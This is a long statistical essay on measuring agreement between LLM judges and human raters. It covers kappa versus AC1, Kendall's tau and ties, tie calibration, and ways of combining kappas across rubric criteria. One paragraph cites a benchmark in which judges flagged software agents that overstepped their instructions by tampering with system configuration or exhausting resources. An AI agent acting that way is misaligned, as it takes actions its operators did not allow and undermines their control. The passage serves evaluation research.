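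AC1 values tend to look high to anyone used to kappa. In the comparison of the two coefficients on personality disorder diagnoses, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. The usual labels would be "moderate" for the kappa and "substantial" for the AC1, but *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the two coefficients aren't comparable and that those labels don't apply to AC1.

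Some evaluators still apply verbal labels to AC1 values. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a video benchmark, had second annotators repeat its quality checks and describes the resulting AC1 values of 0.782 to 0.947 as "substantial to near-perfect". The lowest value is for surgical videos, where the annotators agreed 83% of the time. If each check was a plain accept or reject, an AC1 of 0.782 with 83% agreement implies a kappa below 0.4.

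### What a low kappa gets right

Calling the low value a paradox assumes that the judge has shown it can do the task. Suppose the human rater fails 3 of 60 responses. One judge passes all 60 without reading them, while another fails the same three responses as the human and three good ones.

| | Passes everything | Catches all three, with three false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 95% | 95% |
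| PABAK | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| AC1 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.64 |

AC1 is slightly higher for the judge that does nothing. Of the four measures, only kappa ranks the two judges in the right order. If the criterion is meant to find faults, a kappa of 0 correctly shows that the judge's verdicts contain no information about where the faults are.

A low kappa doesn't necessarily mean the judge is bad. With only one failed response in the sample, the judge has had one chance to recognise a fault, and we can't predict much from that one miss about how it would do on 50 others. The kappa of −0.02 is therefore hardly any evidence either way. AC1's 0.97 is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of it comes from responses that were easy to pass.

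Kappa also falls with the base rate when the judge's error rates stay the same. Take a judge that reverses 5% of the human's verdicts, whichever verdict the human gave:

| Base rate | Kappa | Share of the judge's "not met" verdicts that the human shares |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 95% |
| 95% | 0.63 | 50% |
| 99% | 0.26 | 16% |

The drop reflects a real difference, since at a base rate of 99% most of this judge's "not met" verdicts are false alarms. But someone comparing criteria could wrongly conclude that the judge understands the last one less well. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, found that KR-20, a reliability coefficient from educational testing, also depends on the set of items. It was 0.5223 for a judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free ones. In simulations, changing the items moved it from 0.01 to 0.68 while the judge's error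 rate stayed at 4.72%. KR-20 is a worse measure of the judge than kappa because it doesn't compare the judge's verdicts with human ones, but Zhu's advice to report the spread of the items next to the coefficient applies to both.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) shows how hard it can be to decide which explanation applies. Judges and human annotators checked whether software agents had overstepped their instructions. For two rare violations, tampering with the system's configuration and using up its resources, several judges had kappas near or below zero. The paper attributes this largely to the base rate, but also notes that the disagreements were concentrated in runs with exceptionally long logs, where judges may fail to track how much the agent has used. If so, the low kappas partly reflect a real weakness in the judges, which switching to AC1 would have hidden.

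Evaluators cite imbalance as a reason both to avoid kappa and to use it. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are lopsided, and reports percent agreement, PABAK and AC1 instead. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026) uses kappa on the grounds that it handles imbalance well.

It is better to report the four counts behind the coefficient. Readers can then compute any of these figures and see how many failed responses the judge could have caught. If there are only two or three, the evaluator can have humans grade more responses that seem likely to fail. Deliberately adding failures changes the base rate, and therefore kappa, so the useful figures from such a sample are the share of failed responses the judge catches and the share of good ones it wrongly fails.

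### How Kendall's tau treats ties

The modern treatment of ties comes from machine translation. Every year, the Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT) tests automatic scoring methods by comparing their scores with human ones. Some methods produce decimals and almost never give two translations the same score, while others, including language model judges, use a few round numbers and produce ties constantly. Deutsch and colleagues examined how the comparison with human scores handles this difference.

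Each pair of translations falls into one of five classes: the judge and the human rank the two in the same order (C), they rank them in opposite orders (D), only the human ties them (H), only the judge ties them (J), or both tie them (B). Versions of Kendall's tau differ in how they treat the last three classes.

The paper illustrates this with six translations that the human scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. Judge P scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1. It reproduces all six human ties and orders one of the 15 pairs wrongly (C = 8, D = 1, B = 6). Judge Q scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. It orders the nine untied pairs correctly but gives different scores to the two translations in each of the six pairs that the human tied (C = 9, H = 6).

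| Version | Formula | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ_a | (C − D) / (C + D + H + J + B) | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| τ_b | (C − D) / √((C + D + H)(C + D + J)) | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| τ_c | (C − D) / (n²(k − 1)/k) | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| τ_10 | (C − D − J) / (C + D + J) | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| τ_13 | (C − D) / (C + D) | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| τ_14 | (C − D) / (C + D + J) | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Tie-aware accuracy | (C + B) / (C + D + H + J + B) | 0.93 | 0.60 |

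In τ_c, n is the number of items and k is the number of different scores used by whichever rater used fewer. Each numbered version is named after the year WMT introduced it. τ_13 is the basic formula for data without ties. WMT used four of these versions between 2010 and 2022.

None of the taus gives credit for a tie that the judge and the human share. The three numbered versions even give Judge Q the same score as a judge that copies the human's ratings exactly. Tie-aware accuracy, which Deutsch and colleagues proposed, is the share of all pairs that the judge either orders correctly or correctly calls a tie.

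τ_10 has a more serious flaw, because it counts every tie by the judge as if the judge had got the order wrong. GEMBA, a method that prompts a GPT model to score translations, got −0.344 on this measure when it used GPT-3.5. Breaking all its ties at random raised the figure to about 0.15, so adding pure noise made the judge look much better.

### Undefined groups and the NaN problem

The usual way to compare scoring methods on individual translations is to compute tau for each source sentence, over the dozen or so systems that translated it, and then average the results. If the human or the scoring method gives every translation of a sentence the same score, τ_b is undefined. Software marks the result as NaN ("not a number"), and the average leaves that sentence out.

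If a judge gives every model the same score on a prompt, tau cannot be computed for that prompt, and the prompt drops out of the average. A judge can therefore raise its average by giving tied scores on prompts where it agrees poorly with human raters, which Deutsch and colleagues call the NaN problem. Suppose a judge has a tau of 0.8 on ten prompts and 0.2 on another ten, for an average of 0.5. If it gave all models identical scores on the second ten, its average would be 0.8.

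They showed that this works on real data. Metric-X, a model trained to score translations, produces decimal scores. Rounding them into a few equal-width buckets raised its average τ_b by a large margin, while the number of sentences in the average fell.

The problem also affected published rankings. MaTESe, a method that marks errors and adds up their severity, ranked above Metric-X on the English–German data, with 0.281 to Metric-X's 0.270. But MaTESe's average covered 773 sentences and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the 773 sentences included in both averages, Metric-X scored higher, with 0.296 to MaTESe's 0.281.

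Setting undefined correlations to zero isn't a good solution, because it penalises a judge for tying translations that the human also tied. At a minimum, an evaluator who averages correlations should report how many groups had a defined correlation, and compare judges only on groups where every judge had one. In the example with a 95% base rate, readers would see from that count that a figure supposedly based on 20 prompts came from about three.

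### Credit for ties and tie calibration

Tie-aware accuracy is always defined, so no sentences have to be excluded. Without adjustment, though, it is unfair to methods that produce decimal scores, because they almost never tie. In the English–German data, the human scores tied in 53% of pairs, GEMBA with GPT-4 in 70% and Metric-X in 0.7%. Metric-X ranked 11th out of 18 on this unadjusted measure, while an artificial method that gives every translation the same score ranked fourth.

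Tie calibration fixes this by treating small differences in score as ties. The algorithm works as follows:

1. List all pairs of translations and the difference between the judge's two scores for each. Sort the pairs from the smallest difference to the largest.
2. Start with a threshold of zero, so that only exact ties count, and compute the accuracy.
3. Raise the threshold to the next difference in the list. Every pair with a difference up to the threshold now counts as a tie by the judge, which is correct if the human also tied it and wrong otherwise.
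4. Recompute the accuracy, and repeat until the list ends.
5. Keep the threshold that gave the highest accuracy.

Judge Q starts with 9 correct pairs out of 15. At a threshold of 1, five pairs become ties. The human tied three of them, so the judge gains three correct pairs and loses two, which brings the total to 10. A threshold of 2 also gives 10, and higher thresholds give fewer. Calibration therefore raises Judge Q from 0.60 to 0.67, still far below Judge P.

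The choice of measure changed the rankings on the real data dramatically:

| Scoring method | τ_b (rank of 18) | τ_10 (rank) | Calibrated accuracy (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric-X | 0.270 (4) | 0.381 (1) | 0.605 (1) |
| MaTESe | 0.281 (2) | −0.459 (16) | 0.582 (4) |
| GEMBA with GPT-4 | 0.322 (1) | −0.367 (15) | 0.573 (6) |
| Same score for everything | 0.000 (17) | −1.000 (18) | 0.534 (18) |

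Calibrated accuracy can't fall below the human tie rate, because a large enough threshold turns every pair into a tie. That rate is about 53% here, and the best method scores only seven points higher. On a yes/no criterion with a 57/3 split, the minimum would be 90%.

The floor also differs between criteria, which makes their accuracies hard to compare. In Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), *SPEECHCRITIC*, listeners compared pairs of speech recordings on five criteria. The majority called a tie in 25% of comparisons for emotion and in 88% for audio artifacts. A judge that always said "tie" would look excellent on artifacts and terrible on emotion. (The actual judge, Gemini, had the opposite habit and tied less often than the listeners on all five.)

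Thresholds don't always carry over to new data. For English–German, using a threshold from another year's data changed one method's accuracy by about 2%. For Chinese–English, the thresholds didn't transfer, possibly because 23% of pairs tied in one year and 41% in the other. A threshold can also produce inconsistent ties. With a threshold of 1, for example, scores of 1 and 2 tie, and so do 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 don't. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) instead chooses the threshold that brings the judge's tie rate closest to the human tie rate. This avoids tuning the threshold to the same accuracy being reported, but it doesn't ensure that the ties fall on the right pairs.

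In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, DiIanni and Deutsch (2025) later objected that tie-aware accuracy ignores the size of differences in quality between translations. It penalizes reversing the order of two nearly equal translations as much as preferring a terrible translation to a perfect one.

They tested this with a scoring method that was deliberately given only the translation, not the original text, so it could detect clumsy language but not check the meaning. Calibrated accuracy ranked it 6th out of 26 methods, while their alternative, a correlation between differences in score, ranked it 16th. They also ranked two sets of repeat human ratings as if automatic methods had produced them. On English–German, calibrated accuracy ranked them 5th and 8th, and the alternative ranked them 1st and 2nd.

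The second result is persuasive if one accepts that people are still better raters than the automatic methods, as DiIanni and Deutsch assume. However, a single extreme score can change their alternative a great deal. It is also undefined in rare cases, and they then set it to zero.

### Whether a tie means anything

Giving credit for shared ties makes sense only if the tied responses are equally good. Deutsch and colleagues argue that this holds for their data, because experts produced the human scores by counting specific errors and most ties are between error-free translations. Gao and colleagues caution that ties on a scale from 1 to 5 may be less trustworthy. Two summaries can both get a 4 when one is clearly better, because the scale is too coarse to show the difference.

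Gao and colleagues also tested how agreement depends on granularity, the number of different values a score can take. Three annotators rated each SummEval summary from 1 to 5, so the average human score has 13 possible values, while a single score from a judge has only five. The researchers had judges score each text up to ten times and averaged the scores, which raises the number of possible values to up to 41.

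Gao and colleagues found that agreement measured with Pearson's correlation rose as the judge's scores became more fine-grained, except when they averaged each system's scores before computing the correlation. Kendall's τ_b barely changed under any grouping. They count this against τ_b, because they had expected agreement to improve as the judge's scores became as fine-grained as the human ones. Averaging more scores also removes noise, so the rise in the other measures isn't purely an effect of granularity. A correlation for a judge sampled once therefore isn't comparable with one for a judge sampled ten times.

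Scores that bunch near the top of a scale are lopsided and take few distinct values. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026), 16 managers and a Claude judge rated AI advice on ten business scenarios. The paper computes Spearman's correlation (Pearson's correlation applied to ranks) between the judge's scores and the managers' average scores.

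| Dimension | Spearman's correlation | Judge's mean score | Managers' mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification quality | 0.915 | 3.30 | 4.45 |
| Constraint adherence | 0.898 | 3.20 | 4.66 |
| Agreement with the advice | 0.700 | 3.50 | 4.59 |
| Actionability | 0.530 | 4.10 | 4.61 |

The correlation for actionability was not statistically significant (p = 0.115). Ozturk Birim and colleagues attribute this to near-ceiling scores from both the judge and the managers, which left little variation to rank.

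Judging by their means, the managers' scores can't explain the correlation of 0.53 on actionability, because they were near the ceiling on all four dimensions and highest on constraint adherence, where the correlation was 0.898. The judge's scores are a more plausible cause, because its mean was above 4 only on actionability. Nine 4s and one 5 would give that mean of 4.10, and 36 of the 45 pairs of scenarios would then tie. We can't tell from the means alone how much the scores varied, so this explanation is a guess. It may also be unnecessary, because with ten scenarios a correlation of 0.53 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.15 to 0.87.

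The flattened correlation over all 40 scores was 0.715, which obscures the weak result for actionability. Ozturk Birim and colleagues compare it favourably with the average correlation between two managers, 0.158. That comparison favours the judge because its scores are correlated with an average over 16 managers, which is much less noisy than one manager's ratings and rarely ties, since it can take 65 values instead of five.

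### Close pairs and clear pairs

Near-ties matter even when no two scores are exactly equal. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ReFigBench*, asked AI agents to rebuild scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides. A GPT-5.4 judge scored each slide out of 100, and human annotators compared slides in pairs. For the 2,990 comparisons in which the human had a preference, the judge's scores pointed the same way 72% of the time. Agreement depended heavily on the gap between the judge's two scores:

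| Gap between the judge's scores | Comparisons | Agreement, one scoring run | Agreement, mean of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 points | 306 | 46.7% | 53.2% |
| 2 to under 5 | 610 | 58.2% | 60.7% |
| 5 to under 10 | 816 | 70.2% | 75.7% |
| 10 or more | 1,258 | 87.0% | 90.9% |

The counts are for the single run. When the gap was under two points, the judge did no better than chance. This isn't surprising, since its score for the same slide varied by about three points between runs. Fan and colleagues treat gaps under two points as ties.

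The overall 72% therefore depends on how many close pairs the sample contains. Among comparisons with gaps under five points, agreement was only 54%. An evaluation of several equally good models would have mostly close pairs, so the same judge's agreement could be much lower. Fan and colleagues point out that 72% exceeds the 59% agreement between human annotators, but they don't break the human figure down by gap. On the close pairs, a second human may well agree with the first more often than the judge does.

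In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) argue that low agreement on close pairs does little harm if the aim is to rank texts or models. Swapping two nearly equal items barely changes a ranking, which depends mostly on the clear pairs. They recommend reporting agreement separately by the size of the gap between the two items, preferably measured in a human ranking. The *ReFigBench* data fit their argument, as about 80% of the judge's disagreements with humans were on pairs less than ten points apart.

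Close pairs do matter when the judge has to choose the best of several responses to one prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge scored responses on a 20-level scale. Two responses tied 67% of the time, and among four candidates the top score was almost always tied. The judge could still detect a difference in many of the tied pairs when it compared the two responses directly. Given 3,662 tied pairs in which a reference score favoured one response, it chose a winner in 97.9% of them and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% for small differences in the reference score to 94.1% for large ones.

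## Combining several criteria into one figure

An evaluator who has a kappa for each of eight criteria usually has to report one figure for the whole rubric. Methods for producing that figure differ in how much weight they give a criterion with lopsided verdicts, and in whether they credit the judge for passing responses more often on the criteria that responses meet more often.

### Flattening

Flattening treats every verdict pair as an answer to the same question, with one base rate for the whole rubric. If the criteria have very different base rates, flattening can make no agreement look like good agreement. For example, a judge and a human might both grade 100 responses on two criteria, where most responses meet criterion A and few meet criterion B.

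| | Criterion A | Criterion B | Flattened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge "met", human "met" | 81 | 1 | 82 |
| Judge "met", human "not met" | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Judge "not met", human "met" | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Judge "not met", human "not met" | 1 | 81 | 82 |
| Observed agreement | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Expected agreement | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |

On criterion A, the judge and the human rater each pass 90 of the 100 responses. They both pass 81 and both fail one, which is the average result we would expect if the judge had picked its 90 at random. On criterion B, each passes 10, and they both pass one and both fail 81. The judge agrees with the human no more than chance would predict on either criterion, yet the flattened kappa is 0.64, high enough to be called "substantial". The macro-average of the two kappas is 0. Pooled kappa is also 0, because the average observed agreement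 and the average expected agreement are both 0.82.

The difference comes from the covariance between the two raters' verdicts. With "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, this is the share of pairs in which both raters give "met", minus the product of their pass rates. For yes/no verdicts,

κ = 2 × covariance / (1 − expected agreement)

If all criteria have the same number of pairs, the covariance in the flattened table is the sum of two parts:

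covariance = average of cov_c + average of (J_c − J̄)(H_c − H̄)

Here cov_c is the covariance within criterion c, J_c and H_c are the judge's and the human's pass rates on that criterion, and J̄ and H̄ are their overall pass rates. The part within criteria is positive if the judge tends to pass the same responses as the human. The part between criteria is positive if the judge's pass rates tend to be higher on the criteria where the human's are higher. In the example, the part within criteria is 0. The pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1 both lie 0.4 from the overall rate of 0.5, so the part between criteria is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and kappa is 2 × 0.16 / 0.5 = 0.64.

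A judge could score even higher without reading the responses. If it passed every response on criterion A and failed every response on criterion B, it would match the human on 90% of pairs and have a flattened kappa of 0.80.

Medical statisticians treat this as a form of confounding. In *Beyond kappa*, Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999) give the example of radiologists who are more likely to diagnose breast cancer when the patient is elderly and has a family history of it. Two radiologists who know these risk factors will agree more often than they would from the images alone, so an analysis that ignores the risk factors can overstate agreement.

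Something similar may be happening in *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how chatbots respond to people in crisis. Three clinicians and a panel of three AI judges graded responses to 75 conversations. The criteria are one-off, but each belongs to one of seven dimensions, such as de-escalation or pointing the user to help. Base rates ranged from about 5% for safety disclaimers to about 90% for avoiding moralising.

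| | Flattened kappa | Macro-average over dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians with each other | 0.640 | 0.434 |
| Judge panel with clinicians | 0.732 | 0.563 |

The panel scores higher than the clinicians under either method, but the choice of method affects how good the agreement looks. Agreement drops partly because the lower figure gives no credit for differences between dimensions, and partly because it gives full weight to dimensions with most verdicts in one category, where kappa tends to be low.

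The median model's pass rates on the seven dimensions range from 8% to 98%. If the human verdicts followed those rates and each dimension had the same number of criteria, a rough calculation gives a flattened kappa of about 0.58 for a dummy judge that always picks the more common verdict for the dimension, which makes the clinicians' 0.640 look much less impressive.

Whether a judge deserves credit for the part of agreement that comes from differences between criteria depends on its job. That part is relevant when a developer wants to know which requirements a chatbot fails most often, because the judge's pass rates then need to follow the human ones across criteria. For instance, the developer may want to learn that the chatbot usually omits disclaimers but almost never moralises. The same part is irrelevant when the judge has to find the responses that fail a particular criterion. It also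 doesn't help when the judge compares models on the same rubric, because every model faces the same mixture of easy and hard criteria. An evaluator who still wants to report a flattened kappa can report the dummy judge's kappa beside it.

Flattening also weights criteria by their number of verdict pairs, so a change in agreement on a few small criteria barely changes the overall figure. Han and Kim rewrote the instructions for 5 of the 34 criteria in their medical sample, but those 5 accounted for only 120 of the 799 verdicts in the evaluation. Even if the rewriting had raised agreement on them by 0.10, the overall figure would have risen by only about 0.015. Han and Kim mention this dilution as one possible reason they found no effect on agreement among the judges.

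### Pooled kappa

Pooled kappa averages observed agreement and expected agreement over the criteria, then applies the kappa formula once:

κ_pooled = Σ(p_o,c − p_e,c) / Σ(1 − p_e,c)

where p_o,c and p_e,c are the observed and expected agreement on criterion c. Only the covariance within criteria enters the numerator, so a judge gets no credit for knowing the base rates. Pooled kappa is also a weighted average of the separate kappas, with weights of 1 − p_e,c. A criterion with balanced verdicts has a weight of 0.5, and one with a base rate of 95% has a weight of 0.095.

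Pooling several judgments into one kappa predates its use with rubrics. Banerjee and colleagues describe a method that Schouten published in 1993 for two graders who examine both eyes of each patient. The graders get full credit for a patient if they agree on both eyes, half credit if they agree on one, and none if they disagree on both. A weighted kappa with these credits gives the same result as pooling over the two eyes. Because the unit of analysis is the patient rather than the eye, the standard error accounts for the clustering of eyes within patients. The same approach would work for several criteria on one response, but eight criteria have 256 possible patterns of verdicts, and the cluster bootstrap is simpler.

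De Vries and colleagues argued in 2008 for using pooled kappa in studies with many items and few subjects, where some of the separate kappas will be extremely unstable. Suppose an AI judge grades 20 responses on eight criteria. Its kappa is 0.70 on each of the seven criteria with balanced verdicts, but nearly every response meets the eighth, so the kappa for that criterion is unstable.

| Verdicts on the eighth criterion | Its kappa | Macro-average | Pooled kappa |
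|---|---|---|---|
| Only the human fails one response | 0 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Both raters fail the same response | 1 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Both raters pass everything | Undefined | Undefined | 0.70 |

A single verdict by the judge moves the macro-average by 0.125 and pooled kappa by less than 0.02. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical) categories* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) summarises a simulation by De Vries and colleagues in which pooled kappa almost always came closer to the true kappa than the average of the separate kappas did.

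This is a good argument for pooling if all the criteria have roughly the same true kappa. If they don't, the two methods estimate different quantities, and collecting more data won't remove the difference. For example, a judge might have a true kappa of 0.90 on a balanced criterion and 0.30 on one with a base rate of 95%. The macro-average is 0.60, but pooled kappa is 0.80, because pooling gives the second criterion less than a fifth of the first's weight.

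A criterion has no effect on pooled kappa if both raters pass every response on it, because it then adds 0 to both the numerator and the denominator. Moons and Vandervieren, whose coefficient extends pooling to more than two raters, call this the "always-selected category" paradox. In their example, four raters sort ten subjects using three categories. The raters agree perfectly on two categories and split evenly on the third, yet the coefficient is −0.333, the same as if they had split evenly on all three.

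They suggest setting expected agreement to 0 for a category that everyone always selects, which raises the figure in the example to 0.733. This seems unwise for rubrics, because anyone could then raise a judge's kappa by adding criteria that every response meets, such as containing words. It is better to leave such criteria out of the coefficient and list them separately.

Moons and Vandervieren also let the evaluator weight each criterion by importance, multiplying its terms in the numerator and denominator by that weight. The weights have to mean the same thing for every criterion. In *DistressBench*, clinicians gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 20, but Rein and colleagues warn that these weights reflect priorities within one conversation and can't be used as a severity scale across conversations.

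Criteria that apply to only some responses need another adjustment. For example, raters can judge whether a citation is correct only if the response has one. If two of 60 responses have a citation, a simple average of p_o and p_e across criteria gives those two verdict pairs as much influence as 60 pairs on another criterion. Moons and Vandervieren therefore scale each criterion by the share of cases in which raters could apply it, here 2/60.

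### The macro-average

The macro-average is the plain mean of the separate kappas:

κ_macro = (1/K) Σ κ_c

where K is the number of criteria. It suits a rubric in which every criterion matters equally and has enough verdicts of both kinds for a usable kappa. Han and Kim average over the four aspects of SummEval in this way, and their results include the number of aspects for which the coefficient was defined. Like pooled kappa, the macro-average gives no credit for differences between criteria.

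The weakness of the macro-average is that it gives a criterion with lopsided verdicts as much weight as any other. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash as a grader of students' chemistry answers. On criteria that more than 89% of answers met, kappa was close to 0 despite high accuracy. If two of eight criteria have a base rate of 93% and kappas close to 0, and the other six are balanced and have kappas of 0.70, the macro-average is 0.53 and pooled kappa is 0.64.

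Which figure is the better summary depends on how much the two lopsided criteria matter. If they are safety checks that responses seldom fail, they may be the main reason for using the judge, and pooled kappa would nearly hide the judge's failure on them. If they are formalities, the macro-average makes the judge look worse than it is for most purposes.

Lopsided criteria also contribute much of the noise. If the errors in the separate kappas are independent, the standard error of the macro-average is

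SE = (1/K) √(Σ se_c²)

where se_c is the standard error of one criterion's kappa. With 60 pairs per criterion and true kappas of 0.70, se_c is 0.09 for balanced verdicts and 0.23 at a base rate of 95%. If just one of eight criteria has that base rate, it accounts for about 46% of the variance of the macro-average.

### Stratified kappa and the choice of weights

The macro-average is one member of a larger family, in which the evaluator chooses the weight w_g of each group's kappa:

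κ_stratified = Σ w_g κ_g / Σ w_g

In *A comparison of methods for calculating a stratified kappa*, Barlow, Lai and Azen (1991) compared three ways of weighting kappas from different strata of patients: equally, in proportion to stratum size, and in inverse proportion to each kappa's variance. They assumed that all strata shared one true kappa but could have different base rates. Banerjee and colleagues report that, under that assumption, weighting by stratum size gave the smallest mean squared error.

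Inverse-variance weights are the best choice when the variances are known, but they didn't perform best here because the evaluator has to estimate each variance from the same data as the kappa. A kappa that is too high by chance also tends to have too low an estimated variance, which gives it too much weight. Suppose a judge agrees with a human on 19 of 20 responses for one criterion and 15 of 20 for another, with balanced verdicts. The kappas are 0.90 and 0.50. Equal weights give a combined kappa of 0.70, but inverse-variance weights give 0.82, because the estimated variance of the higher kappa is only a quarter as large. If the judge and the human agreed on every response for one criterion, that kappa's estimated variance would be 0 and its weight infinite.

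A set of eye examinations from Barlow and colleagues' work shows how much the methods can differ on real data. An ophthalmologist and a centre that read photographs both looked for breaks in one part of the retina, in 250 cases with four grades of disease severity. Honda and Ohyama (2020), in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, reprint the counts:

| Grade | Cases | Both found a break | Only one did | Neither did | Kappa |
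|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | 75 | 1 | 9 | 65 | 0.117 |
| D1 | 60 | 6 | 8 | 46 | 0.520 |
| D2 | 70 | 5 | 11 | 54 | 0.384 |
| D3 | 45 | 3 | 9 | 33 | 0.280 |

These kappas assume that the two raters find breaks equally often. Computed from the same counts, the combined figures are:

| Method | Combined kappa |
|---|---|
| Flattening | 0.362 |
| Pooled kappa | 0.355 |
| Equal weights (macro-average) | 0.325 |
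| Weights by group size | 0.318 |
| Inverse-variance weights | 0.381 |

The choice of method hardly matters here. The raters found breaks in 7% to 17% of cases at every grade, so the grade does little to predict the verdict, and flattening adds almost nothing to pooled kappa. Flattening becomes a problem when base rates differ widely, as they often do in a rubric.

For recurring criteria that apply to every response, equal weights and size weights are identical. The two come apart for samples like Han and Kim's medical one, where some criteria have many more verdicts than others. (An evaluator can also choose weights to match the mix of tasks in actual use.)

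### Testing for a common kappa

A common kappa is a more plausible assumption for Barlow and colleagues' patients than for rubric criteria, because their raters answered the same question about every patient. A judge that checks whether a response cites a statute and whether its tone is suitable is doing two different tasks, and there is little reason to expect the same kappa on both.

Statisticians can test the assumption. One version adds up the squared distances between each kappa and the inverse-variance weighted mean κ̄, after dividing each by its squared standard error:

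X² = Σ (κ_g − κ̄)² / se_g²

If the true kappas are all equal and the groups are large, X² approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of groups. For four groups, a value above 7.8 would be significant at the 5% level. The test requires independent groups, but criteria graded on the same responses are not independent. A bootstrap that resamples whole prompts would handle this dependence better.

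For the eye examinations, Honda and Ohyama report a related test with a statistic of 2.70 and a p-value of 0.44. The kappas ranged from 0.117 to 0.520, but the test did not reject a common value, which they estimate at 0.352. This is very weak evidence that the true kappas are equal. The lowest kappa comes from a grade in which both raters found a break in only one patient, so it could easily be far from the true value.

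Honda and Ohyama's simulations show how often such tests miss real differences. They compared two groups using AC1, which is practically the same as kappa when verdicts are balanced. With balanced verdicts, their recommended test found a true difference this often:

| Pairs in each group | 0.5 against 0.8 | 0.5 against 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21% | 37% |
| 50 | 51% | 84% |
| 80 | 72% | 97% |

With 20 pairs per criterion, an evaluator would usually miss the difference between a judge that is mediocre on one criterion and good on another. The test for a difference is especially conservative when agreement is high. It wrongly reported a difference in about 0.2% of simulations, instead of the intended 5%, when each group had 20 pairs and a true AC1 of 0.9. An alternative goodness-of-fit test sometimes reported false differences more than 15% of the time.

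Small groups can also make the tests impossible to compute. Banerjee and colleagues note that X² is undefined if kappa is exactly 1 in any group, because the estimated standard error is then 0, and that this happens fairly often in small and moderate samples. A non-significant result from a few dozen pairs per criterion doesn't justify reporting only a common kappa, and it is safer to report the separate kappas with their intervals.

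### Partial pooling

A macro-average or pooled kappa replaces eight figures with one, while eight separate kappas may be too noisy to trust. Partial pooling is a compromise. It keeps a figure for every criterion, but moves each one towards the overall mean:

adjusted κ_c = μ + B(κ_c − μ), with B = τ² / (τ² + se_c²)

Here μ is the mean kappa, τ is the standard deviation of the true kappas across criteria, and se_c is the standard error of the criterion's own kappa. If the criterion has plenty of data, se_c is small, B is close to 1 and the estimate stays close to the criterion's own kappa. Noisy data make B small, which moves the estimate most of the way to μ.

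Suppose the mean is 0.70, τ is 0.15 and one criterion has an observed kappa of 0.30. The two standard errors below are roughly those for 60 pairs, one with balanced verdicts and one with a base rate of 95%.

| Standard error | B | Adjusted kappa | 95% interval | Chance that the true kappa is below 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.25 to 0.56 | 47% |
| 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.33 to 0.83 | 8% |

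The intervals use a standard deviation of se_c√B, and the last two columns assume that the true kappas are normally distributed. An observed value of 0.30 is a serious warning in the first row but a mild one in the second.

The evaluator has to estimate τ. A simple method is to subtract the average squared standard error from the variance of the observed kappas and take the square root. The subtraction removes the variance that chance alone would produce. In *EUDAIMONIA*, kappa for nine requirements ranged from 0.42 to 0.95, with standard errors near 0.15. That range suggests a standard deviation of about 0.18, which gives a τ of about 0.10. Shrinking the kappas toward a mean of 0.65 would then raise the lowest to about 0.58 and lower the highest to about 0.74. These values are rough because nine noisy kappas can't give a precise estimate of τ. If the observed variance is smaller than chance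 would produce, the estimate of τ is 0 and every criterion gets the same figure.

Partial pooling can hide a criterion that really is bad. The formula assumes that the criteria are similar, with most true kappas near the mean, but a judge can misread one criterion completely. Han and Kim found such a case while checking their set-up. One medical criterion requires that a response not ask follow-up questions. Two of their judges marked a response that consisted entirely of follow-up questions as meeting it. One also gave an explanation, which correctly identified the fault, before giving the wrong verdict. If a judge did this consistently, its true kappa on that criterion would be negative. With a standard error of 0.23, an observed kappa of −0.30 would become 0.40 after adjustment, which would suggest mediocre agreement even though the judge was applying the criterion backwards.

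I would not drop partial pooling for this reason, but it does limit what the adjusted figures are good for.

Partial pooling reduces the average error across all criteria, but it tends to increase the error on unusual ones. An evaluator looking for broken criteria should therefore also check the raw kappas, and have humans grade more responses on any criterion whose raw kappa is very low. It also helps to move each criterion's kappa towards the mean for similar criteria, such as others that contain a negation, instead of the mean for the whole rubric.

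*CalibratedRubric* (2026) uses a simpler form of the same idea to decide which rubric items to keep. It scores each item by how often all the judges on a panel agree:

score = (1 + n_agree) / (2 + n_total)

where n_total is the number of graded cases and n_agree is the number on which the judges were unanimous. This amounts to adding one imaginary agreement and one imaginary disagreement. Three unanimous cases out of three give 0.80, while 90 out of 100 give 0.89. The scores move towards a fixed value of 0.5, whatever the other items look like, and with 100 cases the adjustment is tiny.

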